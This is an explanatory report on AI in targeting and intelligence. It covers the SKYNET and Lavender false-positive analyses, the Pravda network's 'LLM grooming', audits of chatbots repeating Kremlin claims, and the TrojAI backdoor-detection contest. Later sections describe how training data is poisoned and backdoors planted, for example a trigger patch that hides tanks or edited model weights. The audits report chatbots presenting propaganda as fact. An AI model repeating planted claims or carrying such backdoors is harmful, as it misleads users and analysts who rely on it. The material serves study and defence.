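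The effect can be written as a simple formula. If the system nominates N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then:

wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose the system nominates 100 targets a day, 5 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. One wrong strike a day gets through. If the system nominates 1,000 targets a day and reviewers are just as careful, 10 get through. If they rush and catch only 40 per cent of the errors, the number rises to 30. If an enemy then sets out enough decoys to raise the share of wrong nominations to 15 per cent, it rises to 90.

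Vision of Humanity reports that 20 soldiers using Maven could handle a workload that took about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 soldiers shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In that time a reviewer could notice that a picture shows a bus, but probably could not expose a good decoy, because the reviewer is looking at the same picture that fooled the detector. It would be better to request another image, ask for a different sensor or wait to see whether the vehicle moves, but a commander in a hurry is likely to skip these steps.

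People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit called automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become a formality. If 95 of the last 100 nominations were sound, an officer who approves every nomination without checking it will appear efficient for some time.

Lack of time does not fully explain the Minab strike, and more time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to request a new image. The American military had about seven years to correct the record, and reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. Under US doctrine, checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be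 unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

Some targeting experts want more automation. Software could compare each target with public maps and refer any discrepancy to a person, which would probably have worked at Minab. An opponent could exploit such a check by listing a missile depot online as a clinic. A person would then need more than 72 seconds to decide whether the clinic was real.

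Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. That risk also applies to decoys. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If a report wrongly records a burnt decoy as a destroyed launcher, the real launcher may drop off the list.

All of these checks need experienced people. According to an article from Newcastle University (2026), the Trump administration has almost totally dismantled the military's system for avoiding civilian casualties, and lawyers who advised on targeting have been sidelined and fired. The shortage of experienced people began earlier. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely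 find people to fill the jobs.

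## Picking out people from phone records: SKYNET and Lavender

Unlike a tank in an aerial photograph, a militant's phone has no distinctive appearance. Intelligence agencies therefore search phone records for suspicious patterns in where a phone travels, which numbers it contacts and how often its owner replaces it. Leaks have exposed two such systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested SKYNET on phone users in Pakistan, and Israel used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as possible targets for attack.

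Militants and others who fear surveillance can swap phones or SIM cards, the chips that identify a subscriber to the network. Swapping may break the trace, but a model may also flag frequent swaps as suspicious. Civilians lend, lose and replace phones too, especially in a war, so the model may also flag them.

### From phone records to a ranking

Both systems use metadata, a record of which numbers made contact, when, and through which phone masts, but not of what anyone said. Software turns each phone's records into features, such as the number of masts it used in a month or the share of its calls that were incoming.

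A phone's SIM card and handset have separate identity numbers. If someone puts a new SIM card into an old handset, the handset's number links the new card to the old one. Someone who replaces both may still be identifiable if they call the same people and spend the night in the same place.

In May 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, published two sets of NSA slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015) lists questions that analysts wanted to answer from bulk records supplied by Pakistan's main phone companies, including who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards. Analysts were more suspicious of people who seldom used their phones, used them only for incoming calls, often switched them off, or frequently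 changed SIM cards or handsets.

A model can combine these clues by comparing every phone with those of known militants. The simplest way is to average the features of the militants' phones and rank all other phones by how close they are to that average. A random forest is more flexible. It combines decision trees, as many malware detectors do, but scores each phone by the share of trees that flag it. Both methods rank the phones, and the operator then applies a threshold.

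Developers of these systems have confirmed examples of militants but usually no list of people they know to be innocent. For SKYNET, the NSA assumed that a random sample of Pakistani phone users contained no couriers. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which learns from a few confirmed cases and many people whose status nobody has checked.

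### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The NSA's other set of slides, *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015), describes an experiment dated June 2012. The agency had the phone identities of seven al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find others who behaved like them. It searched about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, using 80 features for each.

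To test a model, the developers trained it on six of the seven couriers and a random sample of phone users, and checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this with each courier left out in turn. They then set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers, and measured how many ordinary phones it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged | False positives implied among 55 million |
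|---|---|---|
| Average courier profile, all 80 features | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The last column is the false alarm rate multiplied by 55 million. If Pakistan had 200 couriers with phones, the best model would flag 100 of them and 4,400 innocent people, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. For the random forest without the extra examples, the share would be about one in 1,000.

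The estimates are rough because the tests were small. The developers measured the false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent on 100,000 phones, so it is based on only eight false alarms. Four more would raise the estimated total from 4,400 to 6,600, and four fewer would lower it to 2,200. The test included only seven couriers, so detecting one more of them would lower the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

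The extra examples were also weaker than the original seven. The developers searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model partly learned what analysts already found interesting. The false alarm rate fell, but another measure, which gives most credit for placing a hidden courier near the very top of the list, got slightly worse.

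The developers also ran the models on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 phones that the best model ranked highest, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, while a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The agency took this as a sign that its approach was promising. But people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers, and analysts may have targeted some of them because of the same travel patterns that the model used.

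The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide named his employer but also listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. He often travelled to conflict areas to report, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out.

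Zaidan was not trying to fool anyone. Journalists who interview militants have to travel to the same places as couriers, so more travel data might have raised his score further. In written evidence to the British Parliament, the legal charity Reprieve used his case to argue that metadata shows contact between two devices, but not who is holding them or whether those people are fighting.

### Did SKYNET's scores lead to strikes?

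In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published an article headlined "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". It quoted Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said that the NSA had very few known terrorists for training and testing its model. He added that if the agency used the same records for both, its assessment of the model's fit was "completely bullshit".

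For the couriers, the slides show that it did not. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also describes the test as training on six and searching for the seventh. Ball's broader criticism is harder to answer. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method, but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The seven couriers were people the NSA had already identified. The test shows how closely they resembled one another, and a more careful courier might have behaved differently.

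Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian to the Ars Technica article. According to *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016), he argued that sifting a large dataset for candidates was a normal use of such methods, that the candidates were leads for tracking an organisation rather than likely targets, and that the slides presented the programme as an experiment not yet in operation. The slides describe the results as preliminary and include a person to analyse the travel reports.

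Robbins was right that the slides do not connect a SKYNET score to a drone strike. The 99,000 figure is the number of innocent people the model would flag at one threshold, not the number killed. But a model's output can contribute to a killing without triggering it. According to a column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported that the CIA and the US military ordered some strikes based on a phone's activity and location, without confirming who had it. If a SKYNET lead had entered that process, a mistaken score could have contributed to an innocent person's death. No public document shows that this happened.

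The courts have not settled the matter. Bilal Abdul Kareem, who feared that the United States was trying to kill him, brought a related case, but an American judge dismissed it after the government argued that disclosure would endanger national security. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used SKYNET.

### Lavender's 37,000 names

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, revealed the Israeli army's Lavender system. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender to choose people to bomb. At its peak the system marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

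Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. It drew on much more than phone records. Rehak lists video surveillance, payments and family relations among the sources available to Israel.

The figure of 37,000 depended on where officers set the threshold. One officer told Abraham that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold marks more innocent people, just as it makes a malware detector flag more harmless files. At times officers also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system then marked police and civil defence workers.

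About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of its lists. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

Lavender may not have been much better than SKYNET at avoiding false alarms. Wrongly marking 3,700 of roughly 2.27 million non-militants is a false alarm rate of 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent of SKYNET's first random forest. The big difference is the base rate. For 90 per cent of Lavender's marks to be right, Gaza must have had at least 33,300 people of the kind it was meant to find, while Pakistan probably had very few al-Qaeda couriers among the users of its 55 million phones.

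The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. The checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Fortune (2024) repeated this claim without verifying it. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender marked a civil defence worker.

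### Twenty seconds per person

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. He could usually tell from the person's voice. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Tracking software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his home. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so if it misidentified a phone's user, the strike could kill a whole family.

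Some of the officers defended the system. The one who described the 20-second check said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify senior commanders, but not junior militants.

The Israeli military rejected the account, denying that a kill list existed and saying that Lavender was not a list of confirmed targets. It called such systems "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst had to examine each target independently. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the military as denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has compared Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

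Both sides could be describing the same procedure, since the rules might require an examination that tired or hurried officers cut to 20 seconds. Logs of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would help settle this, but Israel has not published any. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is about when others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists.

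Later work has added more arguments than measurements. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that letting operators defer to Lavender leaves little opportunity to challenge its results. The paper gives a 10 per cent error margin, which matches the figure reported in 2024. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist with US defence contracts, says that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock concluded in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender led to systematic violations of international law. The documentary *Naza*, shown at the Venice film festival in September 2026, includes new accounts from soldiers.

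Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, is more concerned with the number of strikes than with the error rate. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that approving each strike separately made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His objection would apply even if every target had been correctly identified. Not all of the 15,000 targets were people chosen by Lavender, since a separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings.

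### When everyone changes phones

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. It lists changing phones every few months and moving address frequently among the features that could raise a person's rating. The book shows that the commander thought these features were useful, but it does not name Lavender, so it does not prove that Lavender used them.

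Changing phones may be a useful clue that someone is a militant in peacetime, but it is much less useful in war. Suppose that a million people have phones and 1,000 of them are militants. In a typical peacetime month, 60 per cent of the militants and 2 per cent of everyone else change phones. That is 600 militants and 19,980 civilians, so about 3 per cent of the people who change phones are militants. If a war starts and 30 per cent of civilians change phones in a month, the 600 militants are among 299,700 civilians, and the share falls to 0.2 per cent. The clue now points to 15 times as many innocent people, although the militants have not changed their behaviour.

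Something like this distribution shift happened in Gaza. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said, because people lose their phones or give them to friends and relatives. Almost the whole population also had to move. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Israel cut the power lines to Gaza and that Gaza's only power station stopped working, which made it hard to keep a phone charged. Phones would therefore have switched off often, which a model like SKYNET would have counted as suspicious.

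Dead phones could also mislead the army about how many civilians remained in an area. Human Rights Watch examined an Israeli tool that estimated this number from phone locations. If most of the civilians' phones had no power or signal, the area would look emptier than it was, and a commander might wrongly decide that it was safe to attack.

Developers could remove phone changes from the model or give them less weight, but militants could then swap phones with little or no effect on their scores. Developers could also compare each person with neighbours living through the same bombing and power cuts, since changing phones means little on a street where everyone has done it. They would still need reliable wartime examples of militants and non-militants.

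Armed groups have tried to avoid phone surveillance in several ways. Scahill and Greenwald reported that some Taliban leaders had their men put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mix them up and leave with different ones, so that anyone tracking a card would follow the wrong man. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and he relied on couriers. In 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told its members to give up their mobile phones, and many relied on pagers instead. Israel had hidden explosives in thousands of the pagers and detonated them that September.

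Giving up phones removed one risk but created others. Couriers still had to carry Bin Laden's messages, and SKYNET looked for couriers by their travel patterns. These cases do not show that anyone was trying to fool a machine-learning model, because mixing SIM cards works just as well against an analyst following a single number.

Passing a phone to someone else transfers the danger to that person, whatever the motive. Among the Taliban the recipient was another fighter, but in Gaza it was often a relative. Abraham's sources did not say that Hamas members gave away phones to divert attacks, and families share phones for ordinary reasons.

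Israel has also worked on surveillance that does not depend on patterns of handset use. In March 2025 +972 Magazine reported on a ChatGPT-like tool for the surveillance of Palestinians (listed in Klonowska 2026, *Techno-legal tinkering in war*). If such a tool processes messages or call transcripts, a militant cannot disguise what he says by changing SIM cards. The tool could also create a new kind of false positive, such as a relative who passes on a message without knowing what it means.

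## Planted text and fabricated satellite images in open-source intelligence

Intelligence agencies also use language models for open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of public or commercially available information such as news reports, social media posts and satellite images. Agencies want software to summarise this material, but an opponent can add false information to it by publishing a web page, without needing a hacker or a spy.

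### What the CIA and the PLA have built

The CIA's tool, Osiris, writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that people should treat language models like a "crazy, drunk friend" because they make things up. He also said that analysts had to be able to establish "with absolute certainty where the information comes from".

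The CIA had planned for this. When it announced Osiris in 2023, it said analysts would be able to see the original source, ExecutiveGov reported. The Aspen Institute (2024) adds that Osiris builds on curated data and guidance from subject experts, whereas a public chatbot may search the whole web. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

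China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is working on similar tools. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, reviews PLA articles, patents and purchasing records. One patent application, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, describes a model that reads English-language websites and writes news briefs in Chinese. A state-owned weapons institute patented a more ambitious system, whose developers would train a Chinese language model on sources including public text, spies' reports and intercepted signals, then supply it with the latest intelligence each time it answers a question. A defence contractor also claims to have given the PLA an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

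Haver cautions that these documents are not official policy and that people who sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. PLA researchers who adapted Meta's Llama model for military use wrote in 2024 that language models still hallucinated too much for direct use in open-source intelligence. Others in the PLA feared that a rival would use AI to produce fake technical documents for Chinese analysts to find. Haver points out that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts.

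### Two ways in for planted text

Planted text can reach a language model's answers in two ways, the first of which is retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software runs a search and gives the model some of the pages it finds, and the model writes its answer from them. A false page can affect an answer within hours of publication, but only if the search finds it. The operator can stop this by blocking the site.

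False text can also reach a model through training. Developers collect billions of web pages, filter them and train the model on what remains. False text has to get into the collection, survive the filters and appear often enough for the model to learn it. This may take years, but afterwards there is no site to block. The only fix is to retrain the model, which is extremely expensive. John Beieler, the head of AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody could guarantee making a model forget one piece of information. He was talking about privacy, but the same problem applies to propaganda.

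Both routes are forms of poisoning, but neither needs the hidden trigger that a backdoor uses. The weapons institute's system would be vulnerable to both if its public sources contained planted text.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It has almost no human readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, yet the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

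*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked for signs that the Pravda network's articles had reached language models through their training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is only about 0.002 per cent of the 2 billion items in a typical monthly release, but the network's articles could make up a large share of everything written about a minor Ukrainian town.

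Text that gets into the archive may still not end up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, the first sentence of various articles and let it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network accidentally kept its text out of the archive by building pages that load their text only in a browser, so the archive saved the pages without it.

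DFRLab could not properly test the model on Pravda articles, because most appeared after its training data ended in December 2023. A model that can reproduce an RT article when given its first sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question.

### Why two audits of 2025 disagreed

Audits of chatbots examine their answers, regardless of how planted text reached them. The best-known is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim three times, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated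 the claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, when NewsGuard asked why he had done so.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). In April 2025 they put each of 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Eight per cent of the 416 cited a Pravda site.

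Part of the gap comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. An answer such as "reports say he banned it, but this is unverified" would probably have counted as misinformation in NewsGuard's audit but not in the other. The two audits are much closer on citations, which leave less room for judgement. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers, or 12 per cent, linked to false Pravda stories.

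The questions also differed. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later study left out. Because it did not publish separate results for each chatbot, nobody can check how far the choice of chatbots explains the difference.

Alyukov and colleagues also disagree with NewsGuard about the cause. They blame data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. Their evidence is that none of the 96 answers to three questions about well-known falsehoods, which reputable media had debunked, cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from answers to the other ten questions, which were about narrow or obscure claims. If the network had corrupted the models in general, its sites should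 have turned up across all the topics.

This is good evidence against general corruption, but it does not show that the network is harmless. An article in Lawfare argues that disinformation can exploit data voids once fringe sites have repeated a story often enough. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and does not seem to target such voids. But a network that publishes millions of articles will cover some topics nobody else has written about, even without targeting them.

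### Measurements from 2026

Three studies published in 2026 used newer models or many more questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes work by the British think tank Demos, which tested narratives from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about topics without mainstream coverage for its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers for their study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which they summarise in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

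| Audit | Questions | Models | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, three prompts each | 10 | 34%, including some with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, mostly on narrow claims | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 narratives from one fake group | 5 | 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as legitimate |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 70% and 71%, including answers that cast doubt on the claim |
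| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, generated from propaganda and news | 5 | Under 10%, even on Kremlin narratives |

The higher figures, of about 70 per cent, include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48 per cent. These answers made up about 20 and 34 per cent of all the models' answers on contested or false claims, respectively.

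Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. Their study is the best guide to what an ordinary user will see, but intelligence analysts often need to know about small places or obscure units that no newspaper has covered. Planted text is most effective on such questions.

The Global Disinformation Index asked language models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia had not, but its defence ministry said it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. An analyst who asked only once would not have known that the answers varied.

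The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. In a test of four chatbots by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, ChatGPT was the most influenced by biased questions. An analyst who words a question to fit an existing suspicion may therefore get more planted material in reply.

None of these audits tested Osiris or any other agency's tool, so their results for public chatbots do not show that any intelligence agency was deceived. Some used cheap or outdated models, and OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI had since retired and had never offered in ChatGPT. But an agency that had been fooled would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

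### Painted aircraft and a disputed helicopter

On 5 March 2026, five days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a Telegram user posted what looked like a satellite picture of an Iranian airfield. It showed two aircraft silhouettes on the ground with a bomb crater between them, suggesting that the bomb had hit a third aircraft that was only painted on the ground. The same user uploaded the picture to the Pravda network's Bosnian site that day, according to *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026).

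The image spread quickly, and one Facebook post drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, Islam reports in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. The caption said that Iran had admitted to the trick, had used it at more than a hundred airbases and was keeping its real jets underground.

Google's SynthID tool found an invisible watermark that Google's AI models add to the pictures they make. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no statement from the Iranian government or military to support the caption. The story was still plausible because Iran uses decoys, as it did in its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

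An ordinary decoy makes an attacker see a false target, but a fake picture of a decoy can make analysts doubt real ones, without anyone having painted or built anything. If an air force hits 40 aircraft on Iranian runways and assumes that 5 per cent were dummies, it will report 38 real aircraft destroyed. If pictures like this one persuade its analysts that the share was 25 per cent, it will report only 30, and Iran will appear to have eight more aircraft left. The analysts may also dismiss a real jet in the next satellite picture as paint. There is no evidence that any military analyst made either mistake.

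The same question had already come up about a real video, which Israel's military published on 4 March and said showed a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers thought the helicopter was a decoy. Manojlović found no official confirmation of this, and the public evidence does not settle it, but pictures of the site from before and after the strike might. A shadow that moved during the day would rule out a painted helicopter but not a full-size dummy, so an analyst would also need to see the wreckage.

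People shared the helicopter video alongside claims about other decoys. An analyst might mistakenly treat the picture of the painted aircraft as support for the theory that the helicopter was also a decoy, although it provides no evidence about the helicopter. A language model summarising posts from that week could make the same mistake, because the decoy story would appear in many of them.

Fabricated pictures can also exaggerate damage. Another image from the war supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers concluded that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth picture of an American base in Bahrain.

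### Checking where text and pictures come from

The CIA emphasised source records as the defence for Osiris, because they let an analyst open the original page and judge it. But a list of links can make one source look like several. In the Truth Social example, one chatbot supported its answer with three articles from the same Pravda site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, so a false claim can also arrive through a page that an analyst would normally trust. An analyst therefore has to find out where a claim started, which takes longer than counting links.

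Some answers do not identify their sources. In the Demos study, 30.9 per cent of answers discussed the topic without mentioning that the material came from a sanctioned organisation. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

Operators can block known propaganda sites, but this may do little to stop a model from repeating their claims. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the contested claim did not clearly change. The sample was small, but NewsGuard had explained in 2025 why blocking might have little effect: Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so blocking it leaves the originals in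 place. Pravda also keeps adding new domains.

Developers can filter training text in the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. They knew of no earlier model with this filtering. An agency that buys a finished commercial model has to rely on the supplier's filtering.

The strongest check on a satellite image is another image of the same place from a source the opponent does not control. Agencies with their own satellites can photograph the runway themselves, and to deceive them a forger would also have to paint a decoy on the real runway. Comparison with older images also works, and it exposed the supposed radar in Qatar. These checks take time, though, and a satellite may not pass over until after the aircraft have moved.

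Image forensics is quicker but less dependable. SynthID worked on the picture of the painted aircraft because whoever made it used a Google model. A state could use a model that adds no watermark, so a negative SynthID result proves very little. The fact-checkers also used Hive Moderation, a classifier that gave the picture a 99.8 per cent probability of being AI-generated. That figure is the tool's confidence about one picture and doesn't measure how often the tool is right. The US Air Force's experimental targeting model also reported high confidence, though most of its results were wrong.

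The base-rate problem also affects detectors of fake satellite images. If ten of 10,000 images from the web are fake, and a detector catches nine of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine images, only about one in 12 flagged images will be fake.

People can still spot some fakes by eye. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP noticed that the painted jets were identical, too large for the nearby buildings and much sharper than a real satellite picture. A more careful forger or a better image generator would avoid these mistakes. Human checking is also slow. Manojlović's article, which drew on several earlier fact-checks, appeared three weeks after the picture. An intelligence agency could probably work faster, but by the time the article appeared, Maven had already helped American commanders choose targets for thousands of strikes.

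## TrojAI and the search for backdoors hidden in models

Unlike false text on the web, which can mislead any model that reads it, a backdoor stays inactive until the attacker presents a chosen trigger, so the attacker can save it for when it matters. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI to find out whether someone who receives a finished model can tell if it contains a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that detection is feasible but difficult, and that nobody can yet guarantee a backdoor's removal.

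Agencies worry about backdoors because they rarely build a model from scratch. They often buy one, or download a model trained on public data and adjust it with their own. An attacker can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Some large image collections are spread over many web domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace its pictures. An attacker with access to the model itself may not need to poison any training data. Researchers have planted backdoors by editing a language model's parameters directly, using just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

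### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose an army buys a vehicle detector that finds 97 of every 100 tanks in the army's test photographs. The supplier secretly trained it on some pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, labelled as containing no tank. None of the test photographs shows a yellow square, so the detector scores 97 per cent with or without the backdoor. In a war, the enemy paints yellow squares on its tanks and the detector stops reporting them, while still finding other vehicles.

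TrojAI's organisers built object detectors that failed in a similar way. In one image, a patch on a single zebra made the model miss that animal but still detect the rest of the herd. Other triggers shifted the box drawn around an object, which could send a weapon to the wrong place if the detector were part of a targeting system.

Testers cannot try every possible mark. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. With 20 shapes, 10 colours, 10 positions and 20 classes of vehicle, there are 40,000 combinations, not counting size, texture or triggers that tint the whole picture.

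### How the contest worked

The organisers, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams wrote programs to tell the two groups apart. In each round the organisers published some labelled models for practice and kept the rest on their own computers. The submitted programs ran there without an internet connection, so the teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand. Each program estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

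At first the organisers scored these answers by cross-entropy. If p is the probability that a program gives to the correct answer, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln p

A program that always answers 50 per cent receives a penalty of 0.69 per model, while one that assigns 99 per cent probability to the wrong answer receives a penalty of 4.6. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. The organisers therefore switched to AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

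The first rounds used image classifiers, many of them trained on pictures of traffic signs. Later rounds added models that judge the tone of a text, object detectors, software agents that navigate a simple maze, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models. Teams also received fewer labelled models to practise on, from 1,000 in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024, partly because a real buyer would not have a large collection of similar models with known backdoors.

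The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each of the two main types of detection method in selected rounds. The first type reconstructs a likely trigger, and the second analyses the model's weights. Different teams produced the figures, so the comparison is rough.

| Round | Models examined | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
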